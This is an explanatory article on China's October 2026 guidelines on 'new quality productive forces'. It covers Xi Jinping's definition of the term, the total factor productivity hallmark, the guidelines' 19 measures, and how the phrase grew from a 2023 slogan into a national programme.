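# "New quality productive forces" as the frame of China's October 2026 technology guidelines

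## What did China publish in October 2026?

*中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026) is a Chinese policy document on technology, industry and economic growth. In English, its title is "Opinions of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China and the State Council on Developing New Quality Productive Forces". News agencies mostly call it "guidelines", and "the October guidelines" is a convenient short name. The Central Committee, which leads the ruling Party, and the State Council, the national cabinet, issued it jointly. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the full text on the evening of Friday 9 October 2026. "New quality productive forces" (新质生产力) is Xi Jinping's term, in use since 2023, for advanced productive capacity based on innovation and marked by higher productivity.

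The text opens with the claim that developing these forces is an "inherent requirement" of high-quality development and an important focus for it. High-quality development has been the Party's name since 2017 for growth that it judges by quality and efficiency as well as speed. The sentence quotes Xi word for word. According to Xinhua's *习近平经济思想引领中国加快发展新质生产力* (2026), he used it in January 2024 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. High-quality development is already the declared theme of China's plan for 2026 to 2030, so a ministry or province that accepts the plan can hardly treat new quality productive forces as optional.

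### The institutions involved

A Party congress elects the Central Committee every five years. The committee has about 200 full members and meets in full sessions, or plenums, usually once a year. Between plenums, the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee act for it. Xi heads both, so a document issued in the Central Committee's name in practice comes from the leadership. The State Council, made up of the premier, vice-premiers, ministers and a few others, runs the ministries and oversees provincial governments. Each province has a Party secretary and a governor, and a joint document reaches both at once through separate chains of command.

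The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the State Council's main economic planning ministry. Each March it reports to the legislature, the National People's Congress, on how the past year's plan went and what the next one should contain; the latest report is NDRC's *关于2025年国民经济和社会发展计划执行情况与2026年国民经济和社会发展计划草案的报告* (2026). The NDRC also speaks for the government on new quality productive forces. In June 2025 Xiangli Bin, an NDRC deputy director, briefed the legislature's standing committee on progress with them, in a speech available in English as NPC Observer's *Report on the Development of New Quality Productive Forces* (2025). The October guidelines give the NDRC and a Party body, the Office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission, continuing responsibility for theoretical research, strategic planning, coordination between regions and ministries, and monitoring.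 The closest thing to an official commentary on the guidelines was an unnamed NDRC official's answers to reporters' questions on the day of publication.

A five-year plan is the state's programme of goals, priorities and projects for a five-year period. The Party first draws up proposals, and the full plan follows them. In January 2025 the Politburo decided that the Central Committee's next plenum would consider proposals for the 15th plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, and set up a drafting group led by Xi, with four other senior leaders as deputies. Xi described the process to the plenum in a speech reprinted in Fujian Medical Products Administration's *理论学习参考* (2026), and called such planning an important way the Party governs. According to the preface of the *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, the plan is meant to set out the state's strategic intentions and the government's priorities,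 and to guide how everyone else behaves.

The October guidelines come under that plan. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines on developing new quality productive forces* (2026) counts 109 major projects in the plan, 28 of which relate to new quality productive forces. So a good part of the programme had official backing before October. The guidelines add a single list of measures under that heading, with instructions on how officials should carry them out.

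### What "Opinions" are

"Opinions" (意见) issued at this level are directions to officials, although the English word suggests otherwise. The closing part of the October guidelines requires every region and department to act under the Central Committee's centralised leadership and to refer major matters upward for instructions. In Xinhua's *国家发展改革委有关负责人就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), the NDRC official told regions and departments to treat implementation as a "major political task". In CCTV's *如何点燃创新引擎 以新质生产力擘画高质量发展新蓝图* (2026), Huang Qunhui, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described the guidelines as a policy document that turns Xi's ideas into action. The programme presented them as the first national policy roadmap on the subject.

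The October guidelines are not a statute, because neither the National People's Congress nor its standing committee, which pass China's laws, issued them. They create no offences for companies and set no fines, tax rates or subsidies. Their only explicit threat is to officials, whom the Party and government will hold to account if blind investment causes major losses.

Much therefore depends on what ministries and provinces write next. Under measure 4, small technology companies are to deduct more of their research spending from taxable income, but the text gives no percentage. Measure 12 extends the national carbon market without naming the industries that will join it. Measure 15 calls only for a study of a tax system for new kinds of business. All three measures need further rules, and many of the other measures need a budget as well.

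The joint Opinions on the private economy, which the same two bodies issued in July 2023, give some idea of what to expect. An NDRC official interviewed about them by Chen and Yan in *进一步激发民营经济发展活力* said that earlier central documents on private business had led various authorities to issue a series of supporting policies. But the official also conceded that the leadership was issuing another document because the environment for private companies had since changed and many of them faced difficulties. Central direction reliably produces the supporting policies it is meant to, but those policies may not achieve their goal.

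### Productive forces, relations of production and productivity

The vocabulary comes from Marx. Productive forces are workers, their tools and the materials they work on. Relations of production are the ownership, institutions and rules under which workers operate. In Marxist theory, the productive forces shape the relations of production, which in turn affect the productive forces, so outdated rules can hold back an economy's technology.

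That last step explains why a document about technology contains so much about regulation, finance and personnel. Its general requirements include forming relations of production better suited to the new forces. In non-Marxist terms, "relations of production" can be read here as "the rules and institutions that need changing". In the longer version of the official commentary, Beijing News' *国家发展改革委有关负责同志就《关于发展新质生产力的意见》答记者问* (2026), the NDRC official concluded that the faster the new forces develop, the more reform they need.

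The other technical term, total factor productivity (TFP), comes from mainstream economics. It is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, so it rises when a factory gets more from the same machines and hours of work. The October guidelines name a large rise in TFP as the "core hallmark" (核心标志) of what they seek to achieve. Tao and Ma (2026), in *China rolls out 19 measures for new quality productive forces*, translate the phrase as "core indicator", which suggests a number tracked against a goal, but the text contains no productivity target, baseline or deadline. It mentions no calendar year, and its only quantity is in the name of a farm programme that aims to add 100 billion jin (50 million tonnes) of grain capacity. The NDRC and its Party partner must monitor and evaluate progress, but the text does not specify what they should measure.

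### How the text is laid out

The document has seven parts. The first and last are general. The other five each cover one area of innovation, and together they contain the 19 numbered measures.

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. General requirements | Four principles, five relationships to manage, higher TFP as the core hallmark |
| 2. Science and technology | (1) original and disruptive innovation; (2) key core technologies; (3) national research forces; (4) companies as the main innovators; (5) turning research into production |
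| 3. Joining technology to industry | (6) traditional industries; (7) emerging industries; (8) future industries; (9) the digital and real economies; (10) AI Plus |
| 4. Ways of developing | (11) a green, low-carbon, circular economy; (12) green policy tools; (13) an "energy revolution" |
| 5. Institutions | (14) reform to tie science to the economy; (15) market regulation; (16) finance for innovation; (17) drawing on resources worldwide |
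| 6. Talent | (18) training people in short supply; (19) how employers use talent and how it moves |
| 7. Implementation | Central leadership, local tailoring, warnings to officials, division of work |

"Key core technologies" are those that Chinese industry depends on and that foreign suppliers or governments could withhold. Roughly, "traditional industries" are established sectors such as steel, "emerging industries" are growing ones such as robotics, and "future industries" are early-stage ones such as fusion. "AI Plus" is the national programme to apply artificial intelligence across industry, science and public services.

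The four principles in the first part are that innovation leads, that reform is essential, that each place works from its own conditions, and that officials build the new before they dismantle the old. The NDRC official explained that, under the last principle, new sources of growth have to be firmly established before the authorities phase out old ones, or the economy is left with a gap and workers without jobs. The five relationships are government and market; the quality of productive forces and the forms they take in business; reform and development; self-reliance and openness; and development and security. These are so broad that officials could defend almost any policy as consistent with them. The second is the most pointed, since the NDRC official took it to mean that nobody should equate new quality productive forces with particular lines of business.

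### What the headlines left out

The first international reports picked out two themes. Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) began with investment bubbles and keeping artificial intelligence "safe, reliable and controllable". These themes take up very little of the document. The Chinese word for "bubble" appears once, in the closing part. The phrase about controllable AI comes from the last sentence of measure 10, and the term "artificial intelligence" appears in only three of the 19 measures.

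Most of the rest concerns ordinary economic policy. Measure 6, on traditional industries, includes farming. Besides the grain programme, it covers seed breeding, farm machinery, "smart" agriculture and agricultural factories. It also covers mining, textiles, shipbuilding, construction and services. Five measures involve tax, from relief for factories that upgrade their equipment to a greener tax system.

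Measure 12 is largely about carbon. China already has a national emissions trading market, in which companies buy and sell allowances to emit. The guidelines would extend this market to more of the economy, change how the authorities hand out allowances, and build up a second market for voluntary reductions. They also call for limits on both total carbon emissions and emissions per unit of output. Measure 13 calls for a power system with a high share of renewables and "orderly" development of advanced nuclear fission.

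The NDRC official gave environmental and industrial reasons for including energy policy in a document about productivity. The environmental reason was that energy use accounts for more than 80% of China's carbon emissions. On the industrial side, the official cited International Renewable Energy Agency figures showing that the cost of electricity fell by 89% for solar panels and 71% for onshore wind between 2010 and 2025. On that view, clean energy is one of the technologies on which countries now compete, as well as a source of power for the others.

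The two measures on talent cover industrial workers as well as researchers. Skilled craftsmen are to teach part-time in vocational schools, companies are to design courses jointly with universities, and a revised eight-grade skills ladder is meant to help industrial workers advance. The guidelines would also tie researchers' career rewards less closely to the number of papers, projects and prizes.

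Reuters still had reason to lead with the warnings, which matter more than their few lines suggest. The NDRC official gave three reasons for issuing the document: to turn Xi's statements into a guide to action, to steer high-quality development over the whole of the new five-year plan, and to correct mistakes already visible in the provinces. The Reuters story also covered AI Plus, core technologies and civilian drones, but a reader who saw only the headline would not guess that the document also deals with seed breeding, carbon allowances and the pay grades of machinists.

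## What does "new quality productive forces" mean?

The October guidelines do not define the term. They rely on a definition that Xi gave the Politburo on 31 January 2024, in a speech that the Party journal Qiushi later published, with an English translation titled *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (2024). Xi said he had thought about the question a good deal and had taken note of academic research on it. His definition is a few dense sentences long, and much of the later disagreement about the term comes from different readings of them.

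### Xi's definition

Xi described new quality productive forces as an advanced form of productive capacity led by innovation. He said they depart from the traditional way of growing the economy and are characterised by high technology, high performance and high quality.

Xi named three sources. "Revolutionary breakthroughs in technology" is the plainest. "Innovative allocation of production factors" means moving labour, capital, knowledge or data to where they produce more, as when a bank stops rolling over a failing company's loans and lends to a better one. "Profound transformation and upgrading of industries" covers both new industries and old ones that change how they work. Xi did not explain whether new quality productive forces need all three sources or only one. He also blurred cause and effect a little by later presenting industrial upgrading, one of the three sources, as a result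 of turning research into production.

New quality productive forces have the same components as Marx's productive forces: workers, tools ("means of labour") and materials ("objects of labour"). Xi wanted a leap in all three and in how producers combine them, since a robot adds little in a workshop where nobody can program it. Some Chinese economists now count data as a further input. They reason that reusing data costs almost nothing and can make other inputs more valuable, according to *深化对新质生产力的理论与实践探索* (Guo and Cai, 2025), a review of the Chinese literature.

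In the Chinese sentence, a large rise in total factor productivity (TFP) is the "core hallmark" of the new forces. The Shanghai government's *The ABCs of new quality productive forces* (2024) uses that translation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has "core sign" in its bilingual copy of the official summary, *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*. Qiushi's English edition omits the word and presents higher TFP as something the new forces are meant to achieve. Under that wording, the label could still apply for years without a rise in TFP. The Chinese wording supports a stricter reading, in which the rise is how you tell whether the label fits.

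### What the October guidelines repeat

The drafters of the October guidelines packed most of Xi's definition into one long sentence of general requirements.

| Element | Xi, January 2024 | October guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Breakthroughs, allocation of factors and industrial upgrading bring the new forces about | The same three phrases, as things to promote |
| Components | A leap in workers, means and objects of labour, and their combination | The same components, with "renewal" added |
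| Hallmark | A large rise in TFP | The same words |
| Traits | High technology (高科技), performance and quality | The same, with a slightly different word for technology (高技术) |
| Break with the past | A departure from traditional growth | Absent |
| Relations of production | A "new type" that suits the new forces | Relations "better suited" to the new forces |

The change of verb in the first row turns a description into an instruction. The guidelines also take their layout from the speech. Their five middle parts cover science, industry, ways of developing, institutions and talent, in the same order as Xi did.

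The clause about leaving traditional growth behind may be missing only because the text was shortened. But the clause had caused trouble, because readers could take it as permission to leave traditional industries behind, a confusion Guo and Cai had warned against. The "better suited" wording predates the guidelines. Guo and Cai quote it from the Central Committee's reform decision of July 2024, and it suggests adjustment more than a fresh start.

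### Why new technology is supposed to require reform

The last row of the table is based on Marx's theory that productive forces and relations of production shape each other. *新质生产力理论* (Lin, Chen and Fu, 2025) cites his example that the hand mill goes with feudal lords and the steam mill with industrial capitalists. If the technology changes and the rules don't, the two come into conflict. In the commentary that Beijing News carried, the NDRC official called this conflict the fundamental driving force of social development. On this theory, a government that wants the new technology has to change the rules.

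Data is a good example. A hospital's old scans can train diagnostic software, which gives them new value. But ordinary property rules suit things that only one party can hold at a time. The hospital, its patients and the software company may be unsure who can share the scans or profit from them, so the scans stay in the archive. Measure 9 of the guidelines therefore calls for rules on who owns data, how owners trade it and how the parties divide the gains.

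Marx expected such conflicts to end in revolution, but the Party replaced revolution with reform. Lin and colleagues quote the Central Committee's 1984 decision on the economy, which described reform as the socialist system improving itself in an orderly way under the leadership of the Party and government. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most influential leader, added that reform liberates the productive forces just as revolution does. In a 1997 article on the 1859 preface in which Marx summarised his doctrine, Xi argued that China's reforms had already gone beyond some of its principles.

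The argument gives a reason to expect that some rules will need to change, but it doesn't show which ones. Guo and Cai accept that relations of production will not catch up quickly unless the state pushes them. They also list some basic unanswered questions: what the new relations consist of, and whether building them differs from the market reforms already under way. For Marx, the central relation was ownership of the means of production, but none of the 19 measures proposes to shift the balance between state and private ownership. They deal with matters such as pay scales, market entry, tax and inventors' rights, and an economist with no interest in Marx could defend most of them.

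The Marxist version's contribution is mainly political. It makes reform part of the theory of the new forces, so a province cannot build laboratories and factories without also changing its rules. The NDRC official complained in Beijing News that some places had done roughly that, stressing development and neglecting reform. The official said that the two must advance together and that reform is never complete.

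### Quality and industry

In his definition, Xi calls the new forces an advanced 质态 (*zhitai*), literally a "quality state". The word is hard to translate; Qiushi's English edition uses "productivity in an advanced form", and CSIS leaves the word out. The guidelines pair *zhitai* with 业态 (*yetai*), a form of business, in the second of their five relationships.

The NDRC official told Beijing News that *zhitai* is the inner quality of productive forces and *yetai* is their outward form, or carrier. Each affects the other, because new technology creates new lines of business and any technology needs a business in which to operate. The official therefore warned against equating the new forces with particular lines of business, and said high quality should be the goal in all of them.

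Battery-making is a *yetai*, so you can infer little about a plant's *zhitai* from the fact that it makes batteries. A textile mill can be very advanced, and a battery factory with worn-out machines and a high scrap rate is not, even though batteries are in fashion.

Officials had some reason to confuse the two. Xi recalled in the speech that, when he toured the provinces in 2023, he called for new quality productive forces alongside "strategic emerging industries" and "industries of the future". Scholars made the same association. Yin, Wu and Jin (2024), in *新质生产力的质态、测度与支撑体系*, set out to measure the new forces by efficiency, comparing how much output different producers get from their inputs. But they studied only integrated circuits, electronics and communications equipment, computers and office equipment, and medicines and medical instruments, so they could not have found new quality productive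 forces in a steel mill, however efficient it was.

Lin and colleagues object to the sector reading on practical grounds. A traditional industry in Shanghai may be an emerging one in a poor inland province. China's new industries, such as electric cars, lithium batteries and solar panels, also depend on its old ones for parts. Lin and colleagues would instead sort industries by their distance from the world frontier and by how long their research takes, and would let each region choose according to its labour, capital and other resources. Their main test is whether an industry suits its region rather than whether it raises TFP, although they would expect a well-suited industry to be more productive.

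Another way to understand "new quality" is through an older idea in Marxist philosophy, that enough small changes in quantity eventually produce a change in kind. *"质态观"视角下新质生产力的理论演进* applies this idea to the term. The idea explains why the phrase includes the word "quality", but it sets no threshold, so nobody can say in advance how much improvement makes a new quality.

### Three test cases

A traditional business such as a steel mill might use machine learning to adjust its furnaces and waste less metal. It would then get more saleable steel from the same workers and furnaces, and its TFP would rise if the gain exceeded the cost of the sensors, software and engineers. Guo and Cai hold that traditional industries can meet the hallmark in this way. Liu Zhenzhong, who heads a research office on new quality productive forces at an NDRC institute, took the same view in 华尔街见闻's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*,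 saying that intelligent technology can give old industries new life. Xi Junyang, a Shanghai economist, said the same to Tao and Ma in nearly identical words on the same day, so the two statements look more like one official line than two independent opinions.

The mill's gain may be too small to count. Xi spoke of a *large* rise in TFP and of *revolutionary* breakthroughs, and a mill that installs software it bought and saves 1% of its metal has neither. It has upgraded, but Xi left open whether one source is enough. A mill that saved 15% and reorganised its production around the new system would have a much stronger claim to the term.

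A subsidised solar factory that runs half empty does badly on the hallmark, even though it belongs to a favoured industry, may have the best machines in the world and fits Xi's description of the new forces as "green in nature". Its buildings and equipment stay the same however few panels it makes, so half the output from the same capital means low TFP. The city's subsidy covers costs but adds no output, and counting it as revenue would overstate the factory's productivity. The city could reply that demand will come and that a full factory would be highly productive. That may be true, but it is a forecast. In Beijing News, the NDRC official listed what governments must not do in the name of the new forces, including "malicious" competition for investment, copying other places' projects and burning money.

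A company that builds humanoid robots and has no customers is harder to judge. It uses engineers and capital but sells nothing, so its productivity is close to zero by any current measure. Yet the October guidelines list "embodied intelligence", meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the future industries. They also call for exploring workable business models in such industries, so the drafters evidently knew that some don't have one yet. Xi asked for an atmosphere that "tolerates failure". But the NDRC official quoted Xi's remark that innovation does not end with a paper or a patent and has to become real industrial activity.

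The robot company is best understood as a bet on new quality productive forces, which it does not yet have. If the bet succeeds, much of the gain may appear in the factories that buy the robots. Officials can use the TFP hallmark to confirm that afterwards, but it is little help in choosing between two robot companies today. This is a serious limitation, because Xi introduced the concept largely to encourage this kind of investment.

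### What is new in it

Most of the ideas behind the term are old. The Party has long described science and technology as the "primary productive force", and in the 1980s China had an academic discipline called the economics of productive forces. Lin and colleagues recall that the discipline produced textbooks, trained many specialists and had a dictionary of 1,600 entries by 1992. They say it then faded as Western economics took over, mainly because its own theory was underdeveloped.

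Chinese Marxists disagree about what Xi has added. Xia, Yue and Cheng (2024) argue in *新质生产力的思想创新脉络* that earlier theory dealt with where an economy should go, while the new theory deals with how to get there, through industrial change, better allocation of resources and reform. In *新质生产力的三重逻辑*, Zhang and Gao (2024) want political economy to study productive forces together with relations of production, instead of relations alone. They expect the two to combine as "new quality capital", which they think the state should encourage and regulate according to whether it advances production. Gao and Li (2025), in *新质生产力理论的创新特征及中国应用*, add household consumption to the sources of the new forces, although Xi's own list does not include demand.

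Qi and Li's *生产社会化视角下的新质生产力* makes the most specific proposal. They compare the present change to the rise of large-scale industry and call it "socialised intelligent production", in which data feeds decisions in a continuous loop inside each firm and platforms coordinate users between firms. They draw on a criterion from the 1980s that a new tool changes the nature of productive forces only if it changes how people organise their work. This usefully supplements Xi's definition. By this criterion, the steel mill qualifies if its data system changes who decides what on the shop floor, but not if the system only improves temperature control.

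Lin and colleagues also draw a warning from Marx that people inherit their productive forces from earlier generations and cannot choose them at will. This is an unusual, and probably healthy, use of a slogan about technological leaps. They contrast Marx's view with that of the German economist Friedrich List, whose industrial policies, they argue, worked in countries already close to the frontier and failed in most others. They connect the mistake to China's own history, citing the Party's 1981 verdict that its economic line of 1958, the year the Great Leap Forward began, had neglected objective economic laws.

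Outside the Marxist debate, *New Quality Development Theory* (2024), a commentary on Xi's speeches, treats the phrase as part of a widening of the Party's idea of development beyond economics as traditionally understood. Yao Yang, a Peking University economist, thinks the new element is China's circumstances. In an article translated in Pekingnology's *Yao Yang says "new quality productive forces" means improving total factor productivity*, he explains that growth before 2010 came mainly from adding capital and labour, including 200 to 300 million people who moved from the countryside to the cities. The working-age population is now shrinking and extra capital yields less, so growth has to come increasingly from technology and efficiency. This explanation doesn't depend on a new theory of history. It also shows why total factor productivity (TFP), a term from mainstream economics, is central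 to a Marxist definition. The term fits there a little oddly, because TFP calculations credit part of output to capital, while in Marx's theory only labour creates new value.

### Is the term too vague to be useful?

Chinese leaders introduce concepts while they are still vague, and scholars and officials then fill them in, often to suit themselves, according to Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at Lancaster University who studied China's foreign-policy slogans. This can produce several conflicting versions, especially when money is at stake. Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, applies Zeng's account to "new quality productive forces". Its example is Moutai and Wuliangye, China's two best-known liquor makers, which declared in early 2024 that they too were new quality productive forces.

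The scholarly literature fits that description. Guo and Cai found that other scholars had equated the new forces with green, digital, "blue", open, collaborative or computing-power productive forces, and they judged these readings either too broad or too narrow. Lin and colleagues warn against empty sloganeering, but they also use the term to argue for a new branch of their own school of economics. Xi raised the general problem in the speech that contains the definition, complaining of officials who pay lip service to high-quality development and pour "old wine into new wineskins".

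If the label can cover both liquor and quantum computers, critics can fairly ask whether it excludes anything that an official happens to favour. Yao's reading offers the best reply. He takes developing the new forces to mean raising TFP, so any industry can qualify, but only if its TFP rises. His example is the online clothing company Shein, which he counts despite clothing being a very traditional industry, because he believes its suppliers' flexible production makes the business more efficient. The Japanese research institute RIETI takes a similar line in *China in Transition*, where "high efficiency" means getting the most output from given inputs and so a significant rise in TFP. On this view, Moutai's claim is a factual one, and the company would have to show that it produces more from the same labour and capital, rather than just charging more for the same bottle.

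This reply is partly right. The half-empty solar factory shows that the definition can exclude a project even in a favoured industry. But the test works only if somebody applies it, and the guidelines set no TFP target. The test also does not cover Xi's call, in the same speech, for supply chains that are "self-developed, controllable, secure, and reliable". A domestic chip that costs more to make than an imported one may serve that aim while lowering productivity, at least for some years. Officials can therefore cite different parts of the speech for and against the chip.

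Researchers have not agreed on a measure either. Guo and Cai report that some studies use TFP alone, while most build composite indexes. They prefer the indexes for thorough analysis but concede that government and academia share no accepted standard, which makes results hard to compare across studies. Many of the indexes use a statistical method that gives the most weight to the indicators that vary most between places, whether or not those indicators matter most for output. Some include computing power, so a province could raise its score by opening a data centre, even if the servers stood idle.

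## How did a phrase of 2023 become a national programme?

Xi used the term for several months before he defined it, and the October guidelines came more than two and a half years after that. In between, the phrase moved through the usual series of Party and state documents, and each step committed more people to it. A remark to officials in one province doesn't commit anyone elsewhere, but a line in the government's annual report gives ministries work for a year, and a heading in the five-year plan does so for five years.

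### July or September 2023?

The official chronology starts in July 2023. In Beijing News, the NDRC official dated Xi's statements on the subject from that month, and a commentary by Ren Ping uses the same date. Other accounts start in September 2023, in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. Xi introduced the term there, according to a reading pack from the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (NUAA).

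The July date comes from the speech in which Xi defined the term. He recalled that on visits "since last July" to Sichuan, Heilongjiang, Zhejiang and Guangxi he had called for faster creation of new quality productive forces. The July visit was to Sichuan, from the 25th to the 27th, according to Xinhua. 文汇报 (2023), a Shanghai newspaper, put his message on innovation on its front page that Sunday. The highlighted sentence is about new fields, new "tracks" and new drivers of growth, which is much the same idea in older vocabulary.

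A published selection of Xi's remarks on the subject opens with a speech he gave in Heilongjiang on 8 September 2023. He asked officials to pool research resources, use them to lead the development of strategic emerging industries and future industries, and speed up the formation of new quality productive forces. In January 2024 he attributed almost exactly these words to all four visits. He probably first used this wording in Heilongjiang and later attributed it to Sichuan as well, though he may have used the phrase in Sichuan in unpublished remarks. It is therefore safer to date the phrase to September and the thinking behind it to July.

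The September speech also shows how broad the idea was at the start. Before he mentioned new industries, Xi told Heilongjiang to build on the industries it already had, upgrade traditional manufacturing faster, and improve farming, industry and services together. Officials who later took the phrase to mean robots and chips were reading it more narrowly than its first recorded use.

### From a conference speech to the five-year plan

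In mid-December 2023 Xi used the phrase at the Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting at which the leadership sets economic policy for the coming year. He shifted the emphasis to disruptive and cutting-edge technologies that would give rise to new industries, new business models and new drivers of growth. Anyone who read only this speech could conclude that the programme was for laboratories and start-ups, and the NDRC official was still correcting that reading in 2026.

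Xi defined the phrase on 31 January 2024, when he also told the Politburo why he wanted a new concept. He said that high-quality development needed a theory of productive forces to guide it, and that the new forces already existed in practice, so theorists now had to account for them.

The phrase entered the government's work when the national legislature met in March 2024. According to NUAA's reading pack, the annual government report put it first among ten tasks for the year, and Xi raised it at all three of the delegates' meetings he attended. On 5 March he told the delegation from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province, that developing the new forces did not mean neglecting or abandoning traditional industries. He warned against a headlong rush, bubbles and a single model for the whole country. Each place was to choose what to promote according to its resources, industrial base and research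 conditions. Xi gave this speech less than five weeks after he defined the term, and it contains two of the four principles in the October 2026 guidelines, on local conditions and on building the new before dismantling the old.

Over the next few months he explained the term differently to different audiences. In April he told officials from the western provinces that they should develop the new forces in ways that suited their provinces, and asked them to make tourism and other services into regional pillar industries. In May he asked a meeting of business people and experts whether new quality productive forces were the same as emerging industries, and answered that upgrading an old industry could develop them too. He added that nobody should look only at the "new three", meaning electric cars, lithium batteries and solar panels. In June he gave a gathering of scientists a list of bottlenecks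 to work on: integrated circuits, machine tools, basic software, advanced materials, scientific instruments and seed stock. This breadth helps explain why the term spread so fast, since nearly every audience could find a task in it, but it also made the term harder to define.

The Central Committee's Third Plenum met from 15 to 18 July 2024, and its communiqué records 199 full members and 165 alternates in attendance. The meeting adopted a long decision on reform. In presenting the draft, Xi listed what it would do for the new forces:

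- create rules and institutions for new fields of business;
- set up a mechanism to increase investment in future industries;
- use higher national standards to push traditional industries to upgrade;
- draw advanced factors of production, such as skilled labour and capital, towards the new forces.

Until then the phrase had mostly described an aim, but the decision attached institutional tasks to it. The last three items reappeared in nearly the same words in measures 8, 6 and 14 of the October guidelines, more than two years later, so the work was slow or at least open-ended.

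At the December 2024 economic conference, Xi again defended traditional industries, this time as the basic support for growth, jobs and incomes. In March 2025 he returned to the Jiangsu delegation and called scientific and industrial innovation the "basic path" to the new forces. On 30 April 2025 he held a symposium in Shanghai on the coming five-year plan with leaders from several provinces. He said that developing new quality productive forces according to local conditions must have a "more prominent strategic position" during the plan period. Xi's drafting group was already working on the Party's proposals, so this was in effect an instruction to the drafters.

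Xi presented the finished Recommendations for the plan to the Fourth Plenum in October 2025, and the legislature approved the plan in March 2026. The phrase appears in the title of Part 3, which is about speeding up self-reliance in science and technology to lead the development of the new forces. Its four chapters cover original research and key core technologies, the research system, companies as innovators, and education and talent. Part 2 covers traditional, emerging and future industries, and Part 4 covers computing power, algorithms and data. The plan's headings therefore link the phrase mainly to science. The October 2026 guidelines draw on all three parts and group the material under the phrase.

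Official counts of the plan's projects also use the wider meaning. Xinhua assigns 28 major projects, about a quarter of the total, to new quality productive forces. These projects have four priorities: stronger and more competitive industry, emerging industries, breakthroughs in cutting-edge technology, and greater capacity to innovate. Xinhua gave no budgets, and one major project can cost many times as much as another, so the count is a poor measure of spending.

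By then the phrase was also being used to explain slower growth. The government set a target of 4.5% to 5% for 2026, and the plan has no single figure for the five years, only a promise to keep growth "within a reasonable range" and set targets each year. Xinhua linked these choices to a remark by Xi that people should not look only at GDP growth, since China now pursues new quality productive forces. At the March 2026 session he gave the Jiangsu delegation four tasks for developing these forces: make breakthroughs in original research and core technologies, improve how research is turned into products, advance both old and new industries, and remove institutional obstacles through reform. Those tasks cover much of what the October guidelines would contain.

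### Earlier slogans

Chinese leaders had been linking technology to growth for decades, and the NDRC official placed the new term in that tradition. Its best-known predecessor is Deng Xiaoping's line that science and technology are the "primary productive force". Deng called them productive forces at a national science conference in 1978 and added "primary" in 1988. He used the line to justify employing and paying scientists, many of whom the Party had treated as class enemies during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. In Marxist terms, if science was a productive force, scientists were workers.

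China's leaders already accept that science matters. Xi's term addresses a later problem, that Chinese industry uses too little of the country's abundant research. His definition therefore covers resource allocation and industrial upgrading as well as technology, and includes a productivity test that Deng's slogan lacked.

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan the State Council issued in 2015, was much more concrete. It covered ten priority sectors, including information technology, robotics, aircraft and new-energy vehicles, and aimed to raise the domestic share of core components and key materials to 40% by 2020 and 70% by 2025. These targets guided Chinese officials but also drew objections from foreign governments. After the trade dispute with the United States began in 2018, Chinese officials largely stopped mentioning the plan by name.

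The new term covers much of what Made in China 2025 did, but without the quotas. It also includes farming, services, energy and market rules, which the earlier plan either left out or treated as support for manufacturing. The wider scope is a real change, since a government can't get the higher productivity it wants from ten sectors alone. But in 2025 an outsider could check whether Chinese companies supplied 70% of a given component, and the October guidelines contain no comparable figure.

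The closest existing term was "high-quality development", which the Party congress of 2022 made the leadership's top priority and which the new term did not replace. High-quality development described the sort of growth officials should want, but was less helpful on how to achieve it. Xi complained in January 2024 that some officials went back to inefficient expansion as soon as they ran into trouble. New quality productive forces are supposed to be the means of achieving high-quality development, and in principle they give an official who gives up a wasteful property project somewhere else to look for growth.

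### What the October text repeats, adds and leaves out

The October guidelines, as published by Xinhua, reuse a lot of existing language. Measure 1 repeats the four directions for research that Xi gave in January 2024: the world's scientific frontiers, the economy, major national needs and people's health. Measure 11 repeats, almost character for character, his call to strengthen green manufacturing, develop green services and expand green energy. Measure 8 lists the same six groups of future industries as the five-year plan, in the same order (plan text in Hubei Daily, 2026). Because of this repetition, a provincial official can see that the guidelines, the plan and Xi's speech contain the same demands, and cannot use one as a reason to disregard another.

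The differences are easier to see side by side.

| Subject | Earlier text | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Xi, January 2024: no mention | A full measure on AI Plus |
| Future industries | Plan, March 2026: six groups, with demonstration projects, national research institutes and pilot zones | The same six groups, without the projects, institutes or zones |
| Green policy | Xi, January 2024: a better "toolbox", with green finance in the lead | The same toolbox, now with carbon accounting, product footprints and green power certificates |
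| Openness | Xi, January 2024: one sentence | A separate measure, covering joint laboratories, foreign venture capital and flows of data across borders |
| Failure | Xi, January 2024: an atmosphere that tolerates it | No such phrase; risk-sharing for investment in future industries |
| Who is in charge | Xi, January 2024: no body named | The NDRC and the Office of the Central Financial and Economic Affairs Commission |
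| Penalties | Xi, March 2024: a warning against rushes and bubbles | Officials answer for major losses |

Artificial intelligence is the most striking addition. The published text of the speech that defined new quality productive forces does not mention it, although it has a passage on the digital economy. By June 2024 Xi was including AI in his lists of frontier fields, and by March 2026 the plan had a chapter on computing power, algorithms and data. That chapter's title appears almost unchanged in measure 10 of the October text, which is again shorter than the plan. Measure 10 leaves out the government's undertakings to explore paths towards general-purpose AI and to study the case for very large computing clusters.

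The plan is also more detailed than the guidelines on future industries, which is a little surprising because the guidelines are meant to turn ideas into action. The plan would have the government identify future industries and adjust the list over time, set up research institutes for them and build pilot zones in regions with strong universities and industry. Measure 8 of the guidelines keeps the plan's mechanism for raising investment and sharing risk, and adds an instruction to make full use of existing fiscal policies and draw in private money. It does not promise any new budget lines. An official working on these industries would need to read both documents.

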